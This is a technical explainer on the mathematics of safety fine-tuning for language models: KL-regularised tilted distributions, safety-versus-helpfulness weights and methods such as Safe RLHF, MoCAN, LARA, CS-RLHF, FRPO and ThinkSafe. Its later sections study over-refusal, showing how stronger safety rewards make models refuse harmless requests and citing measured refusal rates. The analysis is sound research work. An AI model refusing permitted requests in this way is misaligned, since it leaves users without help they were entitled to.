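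These distances are large for a complete answer. Over 100 tokens, 0.3 nats per token adds up to 30 nats. By the earlier calculation for two outputs, making a one-in-a-million harmful output certain takes only ln(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats. Fine-tuning on maths could therefore move the model far enough to make harmful outputs certain, though there is no reason to expect all of the change to be in that direction. A low residual rate gives little protection against later changes to the model, because making harmful outputs ten times rarer adds only 2.3 nats to the distance needed to make them certain.

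Sabbaghi and colleagues try to make safety training more durable with a method called FRPO. Instead of the average reward, it maximises the lowest average reward that any model within a given KL divergence could have. The worst such model is again a tilted distribution with a negative strength. If that strength is −k, the method maximises

−(1/k) · ln E[exp(−k · r)]

minus the usual KL penalty. As k approaches zero, the first term becomes the ordinary average reward. For small k, it is roughly the average minus k/2 times the variance, so the method gives up some average reward to avoid very low scores.

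The researchers used k = 5 in their main comparison. After fine-tuning on maths or on general instructions, FRPO models refused more harmful requests than GRPO models and performed about as well on ordinary tasks. A Mistral model trained with FRPO, for instance, scored 56.2% on the maths problems after fine-tuning, compared with 55.5% for GRPO. GRPO's safety reward started slightly higher, because GRPO had maximised the average reward, but it fell faster during fine-tuning.

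Sabbaghi and colleagues also report that a smaller β during the original safety training helped FRPO find models that kept more of their safety reward after fine-tuning. Allowing more divergence at that stage gave the method more room to search. FRPO explicitly looks for models that withstand later changes, so this result doesn't mean that a lower β would make ordinary safety training more durable.

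### Why a KL limit covers only one prompt format

A small KL divergence does limit how much harmful-output rates can change. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, says that for a given prompt, the probability of any kind of output can change by at most

√(KL/2).

A divergence of 0.02 nats therefore allows the harmful-output rate to change by at most 10 percentage points, while a divergence of 2 nats or more places no limit on the change.

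Pinsker's inequality is too loose to be useful for rare harm. We can get a tighter limit by dividing the outputs into harmful and safe ones, because the KL divergence between the resulting two-outcome distributions can't exceed the full KL divergence. If the starting rate is one in a million, a KL divergence of 0.02 nats allows it to rise to about 0.29%. This is far below the 10% that Pinsker's inequality allows, but still nearly 3,000 times the starting rate.

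Both limits apply only to the exact input used to measure the divergence, including any system prompt (the instructions placed before the user's request). Training that barely changes a model's answers when the system prompt tells it to be safe could still change them a great deal without that system prompt. An average over prompts can also hide a large change on a few of them.

In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) define a separate unsafe rate for each system context. They also used Qwen3 models, which can answer directly or write out their reasoning first, to measure how much the format can matter when the model's weights stay the same.

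| Qwen3 size | Unsafe final answers, reasoning off | Unsafe final answers, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 47.1% | 52.8% |
| 1.7B | 31.7% | 40.8% |
| 4B | 16.4% | 18.9% |
| 8B | 18.3% | 20.0% |

The difference for the 8B model could be due to chance. For the three smaller models, turning on reasoning increased the harmful-output rate by 2.5 to 9.1 percentage points without any training. A KL limit measured with reasoning off would give no information about the rate with reasoning on.

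Latif and colleagues train a model with a safety prompt and test it without one. Their method, ESPG, adds the prompt because a model may otherwise answer the hardest requests harmfully every time, leaving no safe outputs to learn from. This is the slow start we calculated for p0 = 99%. They remove the safety prompt for testing because people who download an open model may not use one. The harmful-output rate then depends on how well the training carries over to use without the prompt.

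Latif and colleagues limit how far the model's weights can move from their starting values, instead of using a KL penalty. The model uses the same weights in every format, so the limit applies to every format. But it doesn't directly bound the harmful-output rate, because a small change in weights can cause a large change in outputs. A developer would still need to measure the rate separately in each format people are likely to use.

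## How does the weight of safety against helpfulness change the rate?

Some harmful answers are very helpful to the user, so when the reward includes helpfulness, increasing its strength s can make harmful outputs more common. This happens when the safety weight w is below a certain threshold. Above that threshold, the harmful-output rate falls exponentially as s increases. Many methods set w indirectly by limiting the average harm, which still allows rare, severe outputs.

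### When harmful answers are helpful

Papers on this trade-off usually replace the safety reward with a harm cost c, which is higher for more harmful outputs. The combined reward in the tilted distribution is then

r = r_help − w · c.

Here is an invented prompt with four possible outputs, two of them harmful.

| Output | Base probability | Helpfulness | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain refusal | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
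| General safety advice | 0.50 | 1 | 0 |
| Insult (harmful) | 0.10 | 0 | 1 |
| Full instructions (harmful) | 0.10 | 3 | 1 |

The base model's harmful-output rate is 20%. Rewarding only helpfulness, with s = 2, raises it to 91%, and nearly all of the harmful outputs are full instructions.

The insult is less helpful than the advice, so it loses ground even at w = 0. Full instructions have a combined reward of 3 − w, and they keep their advantage over the advice until w reaches 2. In general, a harmful output stops gaining on a safe one when

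w = (extra helpfulness) / (extra cost).

The table gives the harmful-output rate at several weights and strengths.

| Safety weight w | s = 2 | s = 5 | s = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | 99.98% | over 99.99% |
| 1 | 58% | 97% | 99.98% |
| 2 | 15.6% | 16.6% | 16.7% |
| 3 | 2.4% | 0.13% | 0.0009% |

When the safety weight w is 1, raising the reward strength s from 2 to 10 removes nearly all the safe answers. At w = 3, the same change cuts the harmful-output rate by a factor of about 2,700. At w = 2, the strength hardly matters, because full instructions stay one fifth as likely as the advice, as in the base model.

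For a fixed s, the odds of harm fall exponentially as w increases. The two harmful outputs score 1 point lower on safety than the safe ones, so each extra unit of w divides the odds by exp(s), which is 7.4 at s = 2.

Average helpfulness also falls, from 2.81 at w = 0 to 0.98 at w = 3 (with s = 2). Nearly all of this drop comes from losing the harmful instructions, so a lower helpfulness score isn't always a problem. But if the cost model also assigned a small cost to the advice, a large enough w would favour plain refusals over it.

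### Setting a budget instead of a weight

The right w depends on the units of both scores and is hard to guess. Safe RLHF (Dai et al., 2023), the starting point for most later work, adjusts w during training instead. It trains one model to score helpfulness and another to score harmfulness, called the cost, then maximises helpfulness while keeping the average cost within a set limit. During PPO training, w rises when the average cost is above the limit and falls when it is below. Safe RLHF and the papers that build on it write w as λ.

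We can find the right w without training anything, by solving a problem in one variable. Adjusting w and the model together takes a lot of compute and can be unstable.

Write B for the budget. For any model, add a bonus of w · (B − average cost) to its helpfulness objective, including the KL penalty. The bonus is never negative for a model that meets the budget, so the best total over all models is at least as high as the best objective within the budget. We already know the best total for a fixed w, because the tilted distribution achieves β · ln Z. Averaged over prompts, this gives the dual function

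L(w) = β · E_x[ ln E₀[ exp(s · (r_help − w · c)) ] ] + w · B,

where E_x averages over prompts and E₀ over the base model's outputs. Every w from zero upwards gives an upper limit on what a model within the budget can achieve. The lowest of these limits is exact as long as some model has an average cost strictly below B.

Finding the lowest point is easy. The slope of L is

dL/dw = B − E_w[c],

the budget minus the average cost under the tilted distribution at weight w. The slope can only increase with w, because its own rate of change is s times the variance of the cost. So the average cost falls steadily as w grows, and the solution is the w at which it equals the budget. If the model already meets the budget at w = 0, the solution is zero.

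In the four-output example, harmful outputs have a cost of 1 and safe ones 0, so the average cost is the harmful-output rate. At s = 2, a budget of 1% gives w = 3.46 and a budget of 0.1% gives w = 4.61. Each tenfold reduction in the budget adds 2.3/s to w. No finite weight achieves a budget of zero.

### MoCAN and PeCAN

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, turned this into a two-stage method called MoCAN. First, they draw outputs from the base model, score each one for helpfulness and safety, and minimise the dual function on those scores. They can reuse the scores for any budget and any β. Then they train the model once, with w fixed at the value that minimises the dual function.

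They train the model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits it to comparisons without a separate reinforcement learning loop. They take pairs of existing responses and randomly label one of each pair as preferred, with a probability that depends on the difference in combined reward. DPO then adjusts the model until β · ln(π/π₀) predicts those labels. As we saw when deriving the tilted distribution, that quantity equals the reward up to a constant for each prompt.

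PeCAN does the same without scoring models. It trains one model on helpfulness comparisons and another on safety comparisons, then uses the log-ratio of each model's probabilities to the base model's in place of the scores. PeCAN did slightly worse than MoCAN when GPT-4-turbo judged the results. Huang and colleagues also found that its log-ratios predicted human preferences less reliably than the scoring models did.

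Researchers tested MoCAN on a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model at β = 0.1, a strength of 10. They used 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts to predict how the average safety score would change at eight safety weights. They then trained a model at each weight and measured the change on test prompts.

| Weight w | Predicted change in safety score | Measured change, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −1.42 | −1.48 to −0.90 |
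| 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.67 |
| 0.50 | 1.20 | 1.24 to 1.91 |
| 0.75 | 2.82 | 2.49 to 3.07 |
| 0.90 | 3.47 | 3.61 to 4.14 |
| 1.13 | 4.24 | 3.89 to 4.38 |
| 1.25 | 4.54 | 4.10 to 4.67 |
| 2.00 | 5.39 | 5.00 to 5.39 |

Six of the eight predictions fell within the measured interval, and in the other two the trained model was slightly safer than predicted. At w = 0.10, training made the model less safe than the base model. The break-even weight was about a third of a point of helpfulness per point of safety.

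These results come closest to directly testing the tilted distribution's predictions across a range of settings, but they measure an average score from the same cost model that was used in training. The predicted score rises by about 6.5 points per unit of w between 0.50 and 0.75, and by 1.1 per unit between 1.25 and 2.00. The slope is s times the variance of the safety scores, so this flattening means the scores have become more alike. The harmful-output rate could still be falling quickly at that stage, or it could have stopped falling.

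With fewer than about 100 responses per prompt, the estimated w came out too high, especially for strict budgets. Small samples miss the outputs that a strong tilt favours, so the method raises w to compensate. The number of prompts mattered less, and for reasonably large safety margins the estimate stabilised at around 600 prompts.

### LARA: setting the weight when sampling

The same calculation works without retraining the model. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) call their version LARA. They find w from a sample of base-model outputs, then use r_help − w · c as the score in best-of-n or another sampling method.

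The base models were instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B. They trained the helpfulness and cost models on BeaverTails comparisons and calibrated the weight w on 2,000 prompts with 20 responses each. To be cautious, they resampled the calibration data 10,000 times, which took about two minutes, and used the 97.5th percentile of the resulting weights.

For Llama, they varied the budget and measured the average cost of the responses that best-of-20 selected.

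| Budget for average cost | Weight w | Measured average cost |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.503 |
| −3.50 | 0.066 | −3.641 |
| −3.75 | 0.266 | −3.887 |
| −4.00 | 0.605 | −4.131 |
| −4.25 | 1.662 | −4.376 |
| −4.50 | 17.373 | −4.519 |
| −5.00 | no solution | – |

The method met every budget that had a solution. It usually overshot by about 0.13, so the weights were somewhat larger than necessary. For the budget of −4, LARA chose a weight of 0.6, although interpolation in the table gives roughly 0.4 as sufficient. Some mismatch is expected because the calculation solves for the tilted distribution, while best-of-20 returns the highest-scoring sample.

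When the cost budget is close to the lowest achievable value, tightening it slightly requires a much larger safety weight w. Raising w tenfold, from 1.7 to 17.4, lowered the average cost by only 0.14. At such weights best-of-20 is nearly choosing the lowest-cost response of the 20, and no weight can lower the cost below that of the responses drawn.

A budget of −4 also doesn't correspond to a fixed level of harm. The cost model was trained on comparisons, so its zero point is arbitrary. Chittepu and colleagues set a budget of 0.8 for Qwen because its outputs started with higher costs. Someone who wants a harmful-output rate below 1% would have to work out separately which budget achieves it.

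Two public models then scored the responses to 1,024 test prompts, one for helpfulness and one for harmfulness. For Llama, best-of-20 at w = 0.6 had the best balance of any sampling method. It was more helpful than SafeDPO, a training method, and about as harmless. At w = 0 its answers were highly harmful, and raising w from 0.6 to 2.0 reduced helpfulness with little gain in safety. Safe RLHF had the best balance overall.

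When GPT-4o-mini rated the same responses from 1 to 10, however, best-of-20's scores for both helpfulness and harmlessness barely changed with w. The researchers attribute this to the judge. Its two ratings correlated at 0.73 across methods and weights, compared with 0.13 for the public scoring models, so it may have been rating general quality both times. But the result could also mean that w changed the responses too little for an outside judge to notice, as the average cost moved by only 0.6 between w = 0 and w = 0.6. Counting harmful responses at each weight would help settle the question, but the experiment reports only average scores.

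One token-by-token method, based on the work of Mudgal and colleagues, did become more harmless as w rose, according to both kinds of judge. But the public scoring models rated it less helpful than the original fine-tuned model.

### A fixed penalty in CS-RLHF

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, drop the search for w altogether. Their method, CS-RLHF, fixes a large weight in advance and charges it only when the average cost exceeds the budget:

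average helpfulness − w · max(0, average cost − B).

The researchers also include the usual KL penalty. They prove that if helpfulness scores lie between −R and R, and the safety weight w is at least R/ε, the best model exceeds the budget by at most ε. One step of the proof assumes that helpfulness scores can't be negative. If they can, the same argument works with 2R/ε. Either way, the required weight is large: 1,000 or 2,000 when R = 10 and ε = 0.01. In practice, the researchers use a moderate value.

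In theory, once the weight w of a fixed penalty is above the solution of the dual problem, raising w further has no effect, because a model within the budget incurs no penalty. In the four-output example with s = 2 and a budget of 1%, every penalty weight above 3.46 gives a rate of exactly 1%.

Their experiment on w, the weight of safety against helpfulness, compared a weight that training adjusted between 3 and 10 with one fixed at 30, and scored responses to ordinary prompts and jailbreaks. With the adjusted weight, nearly half of the previously unsafe jailbreak responses fell below the cost threshold of 0.5, but many stayed above it. With the weight fixed at 30, every response was below the threshold, but many scored low on helpfulness, including some that had been safe and potentially useful.

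If training had found the best model for its objective, a weight of 30 wouldn't have reduced helpfulness more than any other weight large enough to meet the budget. The drop in helpfulness suggests that noisy training pushed the model well inside the limit, or that the penalty effectively applied to individual outputs.

The two settings differ in both the size of the weight and whether it changes during training, so comparing them can't show which difference removed the unsafe responses. The comparison also gives no curve of rate against w. The paper's main test used 120 jailbreak responses, and even if none were unsafe, the true rate could be as high as 2.5%.

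The safe region is also safe only according to the cost model. When human experts checked 898 CS-RLHF responses that the model had accepted, they judged 56 (6.2%) unsafe. The same cost model scored the main jailbreak test, marking 98 of 120 responses from the 2023 Safe RLHF model as unsafe and only 14 of 120 from CS-RLHF. This gave CS-RLHF an advantage, because Pandit and colleagues had trained it against that cost model.

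### What an average allows

All of these training methods limit a model's average harm score, and very different models can have the same average. Suppose a polite answer scores 0, a slightly rude one scores 0.1, and working instructions for a bomb score 100. A model that is always slightly rude averages 0.1. A model that is polite 999 times out of 1,000 and explains how to build the bomb the other time also averages 0.1, so both models meet a limit of 0.1.

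When a constraint limits the average harm score, safe outputs can also offset harmful ones. Suppose safe answers score −5, harmful answers score 5, and the average must be at most −4. Then up to 10% of the model's answers can be harmful. If training lowers the score of safe answers to −10, the same limit allows up to 40%. Scoring harmful outputs 1 and all others 0 prevents this, because the average score is then the harmful-output rate. However, this method gives an insult the same score as a bomb recipe.

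A model can also meet a budget on the average rate while having a high rate on one prompt. Suppose a set has 99 prompts like the four-output example, and one prompt on which full instructions have a helpfulness of 7 instead of 3. With s = 2 and a budget of 1% over the whole set, solving the dual problem gives w = 4.35. The rate is then 0.17% on each of the 99 prompts and 83% on the last one, so the model meets the budget but will probably give the instructions to anyone who asks that last question.

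Chittepu and colleagues accept that a limit on expected cost can miss rare but severe failures, and cite another 2026 paper by several of the same researchers that constrains the whole distribution of costs. The simplest such constraint requires the new model to exceed each cost level no more often than a reference model does. The model that explained the bomb once in 1,000 answers would violate this constraint if the reference model never explained it.

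### Limits on every output

A stricter approach applies the limit to each output separately. Pandit and colleagues reject this for training, because optimising against the worst possible response would be brittle, but they use it for best-of-n. Their rule draws n responses and returns the one with the highest value of

r_help − w · max(0, c − d),

where d is the highest acceptable cost for a single response. A response below the limit earns nothing extra for being even safer, so safe outputs can no longer pay for harmful ones. If at least one of the n responses is within the limit and w is large enough, the returned response exceeds the limit by at most a small ε. The size of w follows the same formula as before.

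The difficult prompt from the last example shows why w must be large. With w = 4.35 and d = 0, full instructions outscore everything else, so best-of-10 returns them whenever it draws them, which happens 65% of the time. Drawing more samples would raise that rate. With any w above 7, a plain refusal outscores the full instructions, and best-of-10 returns something harmful only if all ten draws are harmful, which happens about once in ten million attempts, however helpful the harmful answers are.

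At that point, if at least one response is within the limit, the rule works like the safety filter described earlier. It therefore guarantees only that the chosen response's learned cost is within the limit. A harmful response can still be chosen for its helpfulness if the cost model scores it too low.

Pandit and colleagues report that with ten samples, more than 90% of the selected responses were safe, compared with 60% for Safe RLHF. Any remaining harm probably comes from the two sources described earlier, hard prompts and grader mistakes.

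## What does a stronger safety reward do to variety and to refusals?

Whether a stronger safety reward makes a model's safe answers more alike or its refusals more common depends on how the grader scores safe outputs relative to one another. If they all get the same score, strengthening the reward only removes harm. If refusals score slightly higher than useful answers, the model refuses more and more as the reward strength s rises, long after nearly all the harm has gone.

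### When all safe outputs score the same

With a pass/fail grader, the tilt doesn't change the relative probabilities of accepted outputs. As s grows, the tilted distribution approaches the base model's distribution conditioned on acceptance, where rejected outputs have zero probability and the probabilities of accepted outputs are scaled up by the same factor.

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) prove a lemma in *THINKSAFE* that extends our earlier result on removing all harmful outputs to removing all outputs that a filter rejects, including harmless ones rejected by mistake. If the base model produces an accepted output with probability α, a model that never produces rejected outputs must have a KL divergence of at least −ln α nats from the base model. Only conditioning the base model on acceptance achieves this minimum.

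Conditioning also limits side effects, because it can change the average of any score between 0 and 1, such as the share of correct answers, by at most 1 − α, where α is the share of outputs the filter accepts. If a filter accepts 98% of a model's answers to maths questions, conditioning on acceptance can't lower its accuracy by more than 2 percentage points. This limit applies to the target distribution, and a model trained imperfectly to match that distribution can change further.

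### When refusals score slightly higher

Suppose someone asks which household chemicals are dangerous to mix. The base model refuses 10% of the time, gives a cautious answer 30% of the time, gives a full, safe answer 50% of the time, and explains how to poison someone the other 10% of the time. A hypothetical grader scores these outputs 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 and 0, respectively.

| Strength s | Refusal | Cautious answer | Full answer | Harmful |
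|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 30% | 50% | 10% |
| 2 | 14% | 35% | 48% | 1.9% |
| 5 | 21% | 39% | 39% | 0.14% |
| 10 | 36% | 40% | 24% | 0.002% |
| 20 | 67% | 27% | 6% | 0.0000001% |
| 50 | 98% | 2% | 0.02% | effectively 0 |

Raising the safety reward's strength, s, from 0 to 5 adds about one refusal for every harmful output it prevents. Raising it from 5 to 10 adds about 100 refusals per harmful output prevented, and raising it from 10 to 20 adds about 19,000. A pass/fail grader would have reduced the harmful-output rate to 0.0005% at s = 10 without ever raising refusals above 11%.

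The strength at which one output overtakes another follows from a formula in GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. Two outputs become equally likely when

s = ln( π₀(y₁)/π₀(y₂) ) / ( r(y₂) − r(y₁) ).

Here cautious answers overtake full ones at s = 5.1, refusals overtake full answers at 8.0, and refusals overtake cautious answers at 11.0. Much higher strengths are common in practice. GX-Chen and colleagues give the example of β = 0.001, which is a strength of 1,000. At that strength, a score difference of 0.1 multiplies the ratio of two outputs' probabilities by more than 10⁴³.

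Best-of-n is even more sensitive to small differences in score. If refusals score only slightly higher than other responses, it returns a refusal whenever the n draws include one, which happens 34% of the time at n = 4 and 65% at n = 10.

The side effect extends to harmless requests, because developers normally use one strength for every prompt. Suppose the base model refuses a harmless request 1% of the time, and the grader scores refusals 0.2 points above answers. We found earlier that reducing a 99% harmful-output rate to one in a million requires s = 18.4 when the gap is 1. At that strength, the model refuses the harmless request 29% of the time. Choosing a strength for the hardest prompts therefore also determines how often the model refuses harmless ones.

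### Ways to measure variety

Entropy, −Σ π(y) · ln π(y), measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. It is zero when one output is certain and ln k when k outputs are equally likely. Over the four kinds of output in the table, entropy falls from 1.17 nats at s = 0 to 0.10 at s = 50. But a developer who tracked only entropy would miss much of the shift, because it stays at about 1.08 from s = 2 to s = 10 while refusals rise from 14% to 36%. Refusals start out rare, so making them more common at first evens out the mix.

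Entropy over whole texts is also hard to interpret, because two wordings of the same refusal count as different outputs. Researchers therefore also count distinct short sequences of words (n-grams), measure how far apart the outputs lie in a numerical representation of their meaning, or count groups of outputs that differ in substance.

These measures can give conflicting results. GX-Chen and colleagues used a general-purpose reward model to train Qwen3-1.7B on user conversations, then measured how varied its answers to creative questions were. RLOO is a policy-gradient method similar to GRPO.

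| Model | N-gram variety | Spread of meaning | Distinct kinds of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |

Training increased the variety of wording but reduced the spread of meaning by about 12%. The number of distinct kinds of answer changed by less than the standard error of about 0.25. The experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues only partly supports their claim that reinforcement learning usually reduces variety, for which they cite 2023 work by Kirk and colleagues on how RLHF affects generalisation and diversity.

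The reward in that experiment was also not a safety reward, and the comparison doesn't show how variety changes with s. Sabbaghi and colleagues trained for safety, and they note that a smaller β typically lowers the entropy of a model's outputs. They chose β partly to keep entropy roughly constant, so their main results come from models that lost little entropy.

### Training can narrow a model more than the tilt does

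GX-Chen and colleagues found that a model can lose variety even when different answers earn equal rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to output 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format and 0 for anything else. They used several values of β, including 0.001 and 0.03, and several random seeds. All but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing only one of the two numbers, usually 1, which the base model already preferred.

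The researchers trace this to the objective, which preserves the base model's relative probabilities among equally rewarded outputs. That would explain why a base model that favors one output still favors it after training, but not why some runs settled on 2. The tilted distribution, which is the target of training, has the same ratio of 1s to 2s for every seed and β, so training must have moved those models away from it.

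Even training without sampling noise can narrow a model along the way. Take the earlier model with a separate logit for each output, and give it two safe outputs with probabilities of 60% and 30% and a harmful one with 10%. Both safe outputs score D points more than the harmful one, and there is no KL penalty. A policy gradient changes each logit in proportion to that output's probability, so the more common safe output gains faster. The logarithm of the ratio between the two grows at a rate of

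D · p · (π₁ − π₂),

where p is the current harmful-output rate and π₁ and π₂ are the probabilities of the safe outputs. Solving the equations gives the following.

| Harmful-output rate | More common output's share of safe outputs |
|---|---|
| 10% | 67% |
| 1% | 80% |
| 0.1% | 91% |
| 0.01% | 97% |

A KL penalty would eventually restore the original ratio of two to one, but its effect is weak when β is small. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the related argument that maximising expected reward creates the pressure to collapse and the KL penalty only counteracts it.

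An appendix to *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that KL regularisation prevents collapse, but only in the sense that the optimum gives every output a probability above zero if the base model does. This offers little protection, because that probability can be very small. At s = 50 in the household-chemicals example, a user would see a full answer about once in 4,500 attempts.

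### Reversing the KL penalty

Some developers penalise KL(π₀‖π) instead of KL(π‖π₀), hoping to keep more of the base model's variety. GX-Chen and colleagues show that this changes the target to

π(y) = β · π₀(y) / (Λ − r(y)),

where Λ is the constant, larger than any reward, that makes the probabilities sum to one. Outputs with equal rewards again keep their relative probabilities.

Reversing the penalty makes residual harm fall roughly in proportion to 1/s instead of exponentially. In the household-chemicals example at s = 50, the reversed penalty leaves full answers at 4.9% instead of 0.02%, but it also leaves harm at 0.2%. At s = 10, it produces both more refusals (51% instead of 36%) and more harm (1% instead of 0.002%).

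Developers may also use the reversed penalty unintentionally. GX-Chen and colleagues cite work by Tang and Munos suggesting that common implementations of GRPO estimate the penalty in the wrong direction. If so, the exponential prediction doesn't apply to those implementations, even at convergence. Anyone comparing a GRPO run with the tilted distribution should therefore check which penalty the code computes.

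### Measured refusals of harmless requests

Over-refusal is the refusal of harmless requests. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) describes the two main test sets for it, XSTest and OR-Bench, as harmless prompts with superficially risky wording. XSTest has 250 of these, along with 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) says XSTest may have become too easy for the best models, so a low refusal rate on its harmless prompts doesn't rule out over-refusal on harder ones.

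The clearest measurements come from Lee and colleagues, who compared ways of restoring safety to reasoning models. One method, DirectRefusal, trains the model to refuse harmful prompts immediately after a fixed, content-free line of reasoning. Their method, ThinkSafe, has the model write its own training examples. They add the instruction "The following prompt is harmful. You should refuse to answer the prompt." to harmful prompts and leave harmless ones unchanged. They then train the model on the responses that Llama Guard 3 accepts.

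| Qwen3 size | Harmless prompts refused: before | DirectRefusal | ThinkSafe | Harmful answers on HarmBench: before | DirectRefusal | ThinkSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 5.2% | 83.6% | 6.4% | 68.4% | 43.9% | 40.4% |
| 1.7B | 1.2% | 61.6% | 2.0% | 52.7% | 38.5% | 28.7% |
| 4B | 0.8% | 32.0% | 2.8% | 38.2% | 33.1% | 9.6% |
| 8B | 0.4% | 37.6% | 1.2% | 35.1% | 24.4% | 9.1% |

ThinkSafe reduced harmful outputs more than DirectRefusal at every size and added very few refusals, so making a model safer doesn't have to cause over-refusal. The harm figures probably make ThinkSafe look safer than it is, because Llama Guard 3 both selected its training examples and judged the results. The refusal figures don't have this problem, because WildGuard, a different model, judged those.

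On another model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, reducing harmful answers did conflict with avoiding refusals of harmless prompts. STAR-1, a method that trains on 1,000 selected examples from a larger model, cut harmful answers on the StrongREJECT benchmark from 54.0% to 3.5% but raised refusals of harmless prompts from 0.4% to 12.0%. ThinkSafe cut harmful answers only to 26.5% but raised these refusals only to 1.6%.

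ThinkSafe follows the lemma exactly only on harmless prompts. On harmful prompts, adding the instruction changes the mix of accepted responses, presumably towards refusals, so the target is further from the base model than necessary. Lee and colleagues needed the instruction because plain filtering yields too few safe responses to the prompts that matter most. In their comparison without it, they kept a prompt only if all five sampled responses passed. A prompt with a 50% acceptance rate meets that condition only 3% of the time, so the training set consisted mostly of prompts the model already handled well. For the 8B model, the average of three harm rates and the over-refusal rate was 21.3% after this training, slightly worse than the 19.6% before it.

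Other papers report widely varying results. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026), a model trained to give a fixed refusal to harmful prompts refused 9.2% of the harmless XSTest prompts and only 76.0% of the unsafe ones. In *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026), safety training barely changed over-refusal. Mistral-7B refused 1.33% of 913 prompts from the hard part of OR-Bench, and the safety-trained SafeMoE-XL refused 1.86%. This difference of about five prompts could be due to chance. The refusal detector compared the openings of responses with standard refusal templates, so it may have missed refusals with unusual wording.

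All these experiments compare training methods or data, not reward strengths. They show that safety training can raise refusals by anything from almost nothing to nearly 80 percentage points. To test the rise with s in the household-chemicals example, researchers would have to train the same model with the same grader at several reward strengths and measure harm and over-refusal at each.

### Giving safe answers the same score

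The simplest remedy is to give every output above a cut-off the same score, so that a strong reward can't favour refusals over safe answers. But the reward can then no longer use the grader's finer distinctions to remove harmful outputs that pass the cut-off. As with grader mistakes, those outputs set a floor on the harmful-output rate. A developer who trusts the grader's distinctions among high scores might forgo the cut-off and accept some extra refusals to get below that floor.

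GX-Chen and colleagues go further with a method called MARA. It takes the base model's most likely output z among those above the threshold, then replaces the reward of every other output y above the threshold with

r(z) + β · ( ln π₀(z) − ln π₀(y) ).

The added term cancels the base model's preferences, so all outputs above the threshold become equally likely. On the task with 1s and 2s, many runs with this term produced both numbers about equally often. On the creative questions, the version with the reversed KL penalty raised the number of distinct kinds of answer to 4.62, but the spread of meaning stayed at GRPO's 0.193.

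Equal probabilities are a poor goal for safety. In the household-chemicals example, MARA would raise refusals from 10% to 33%, whereas a plain threshold would raise them to 11%. If the grader wrongly accepts a rare harmful output, MARA would also make that output as likely as the most common safe answer. GX-Chen and colleagues tested MARA on the number task, creative questions and drug discovery, none of which would reveal this problem.

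### Tempering the base model

Wang and colleagues adjust the base distribution as well as the reward, sampling in proportion to

π₀(y)^a · exp(s · r(y)).

The ordinary tilt has a = 1. A larger a sharpens the base model's distribution, and a smaller one flattens it. With a = 2 and s = 10, refusals in the household-chemicals example fall from 36% to 13%, because the base model is more likely to answer than to refuse. Harm also falls slightly.

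But that calculation treats each kind of answer as a single output. Suppose the refusal is one stock sentence, while each of the other three kinds comes in 1,000 equally likely wordings. Each of those wordings is then much less likely than the refusal. Setting a = 2 now raises refusals to 99%, whereas a = 0.5 lowers them to 3% and raises harm from 0.002% to 0.005%. Whether to raise or lower a therefore depends on how many wordings the model has for each kind of answer. On a prompt where the most likely outputs are harmful, sharpening also strengthens the tendency that the safety reward is supposed to overcome.

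Wang and colleagues tested how tempering affects accuracy. In one experiment, a model answered multiple-choice science questions with help from an artificial grader whose error rate they controlled. They chose a and s using 200 questions and tested on the other 4,041. As the grader got worse, the method fell back towards the model's own accuracy instead of following the grader's mistakes. They suggest safety as a topic for later work, so the effect of tempering on refusals is still unknown.

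### Rewarding safe answers that help

A developer can also make useful answers score higher than refusals. Suppose we add helpfulness scores of 0 for a refusal, 0.15 for a cautious answer and 0.3 for both full answers and harmful ones. At s = 10, refusals in the household-chemicals example fall from 36% to 5%, while harmful answers rise from 0.002% to 0.005%. Increasing the strength now makes refusals rarer, down to 0.1% at s = 50. The helpfulness scores have to be small enough that they don't raise the total score of harmful answers too much, which is the problem of choosing w from the previous section.

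Sabbaghi and colleagues avoid that problem by using different rewards for different prompts. Their training set has 1,000 harmful prompts, for which the reward measures only safety, and 1,000 harmless ones from OR-Bench, for which it measures only helpfulness. The helpfulness reward rose slightly during training, and they take this to mean that the models avoided over-refusal. This evidence is indirect, because the average score can rise even if the models refuse a few more prompts. The approach also requires someone to sort the training prompts in advance, which is hardest for ambiguous requests.

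*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) focuses on those ambiguous requests. Ordinary reinforcement learning applies the score of the final answer to the whole output, including the reasoning before it. The researchers instead used competing rewards to train a small reasoning model, SEAR-1.5B, to look for harmless interpretations of a request before refusing. They report that it balances safety and refusals better than other open models of its type and size.

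The choice of harmless training prompts also affects over-refusal. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) attributes over-refusal to cues in harmful training prompts that a model learns to associate with refusing, so that it also refuses harmless prompts containing them. When the researchers trained Llama 2 for safety using Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, as the harmless examples, refusals of harmless prompts rose sharply. Replacing Alpaca with harmless prompts that contain the same cues kept these refusals much lower and still made the model safer on harmful prompts.
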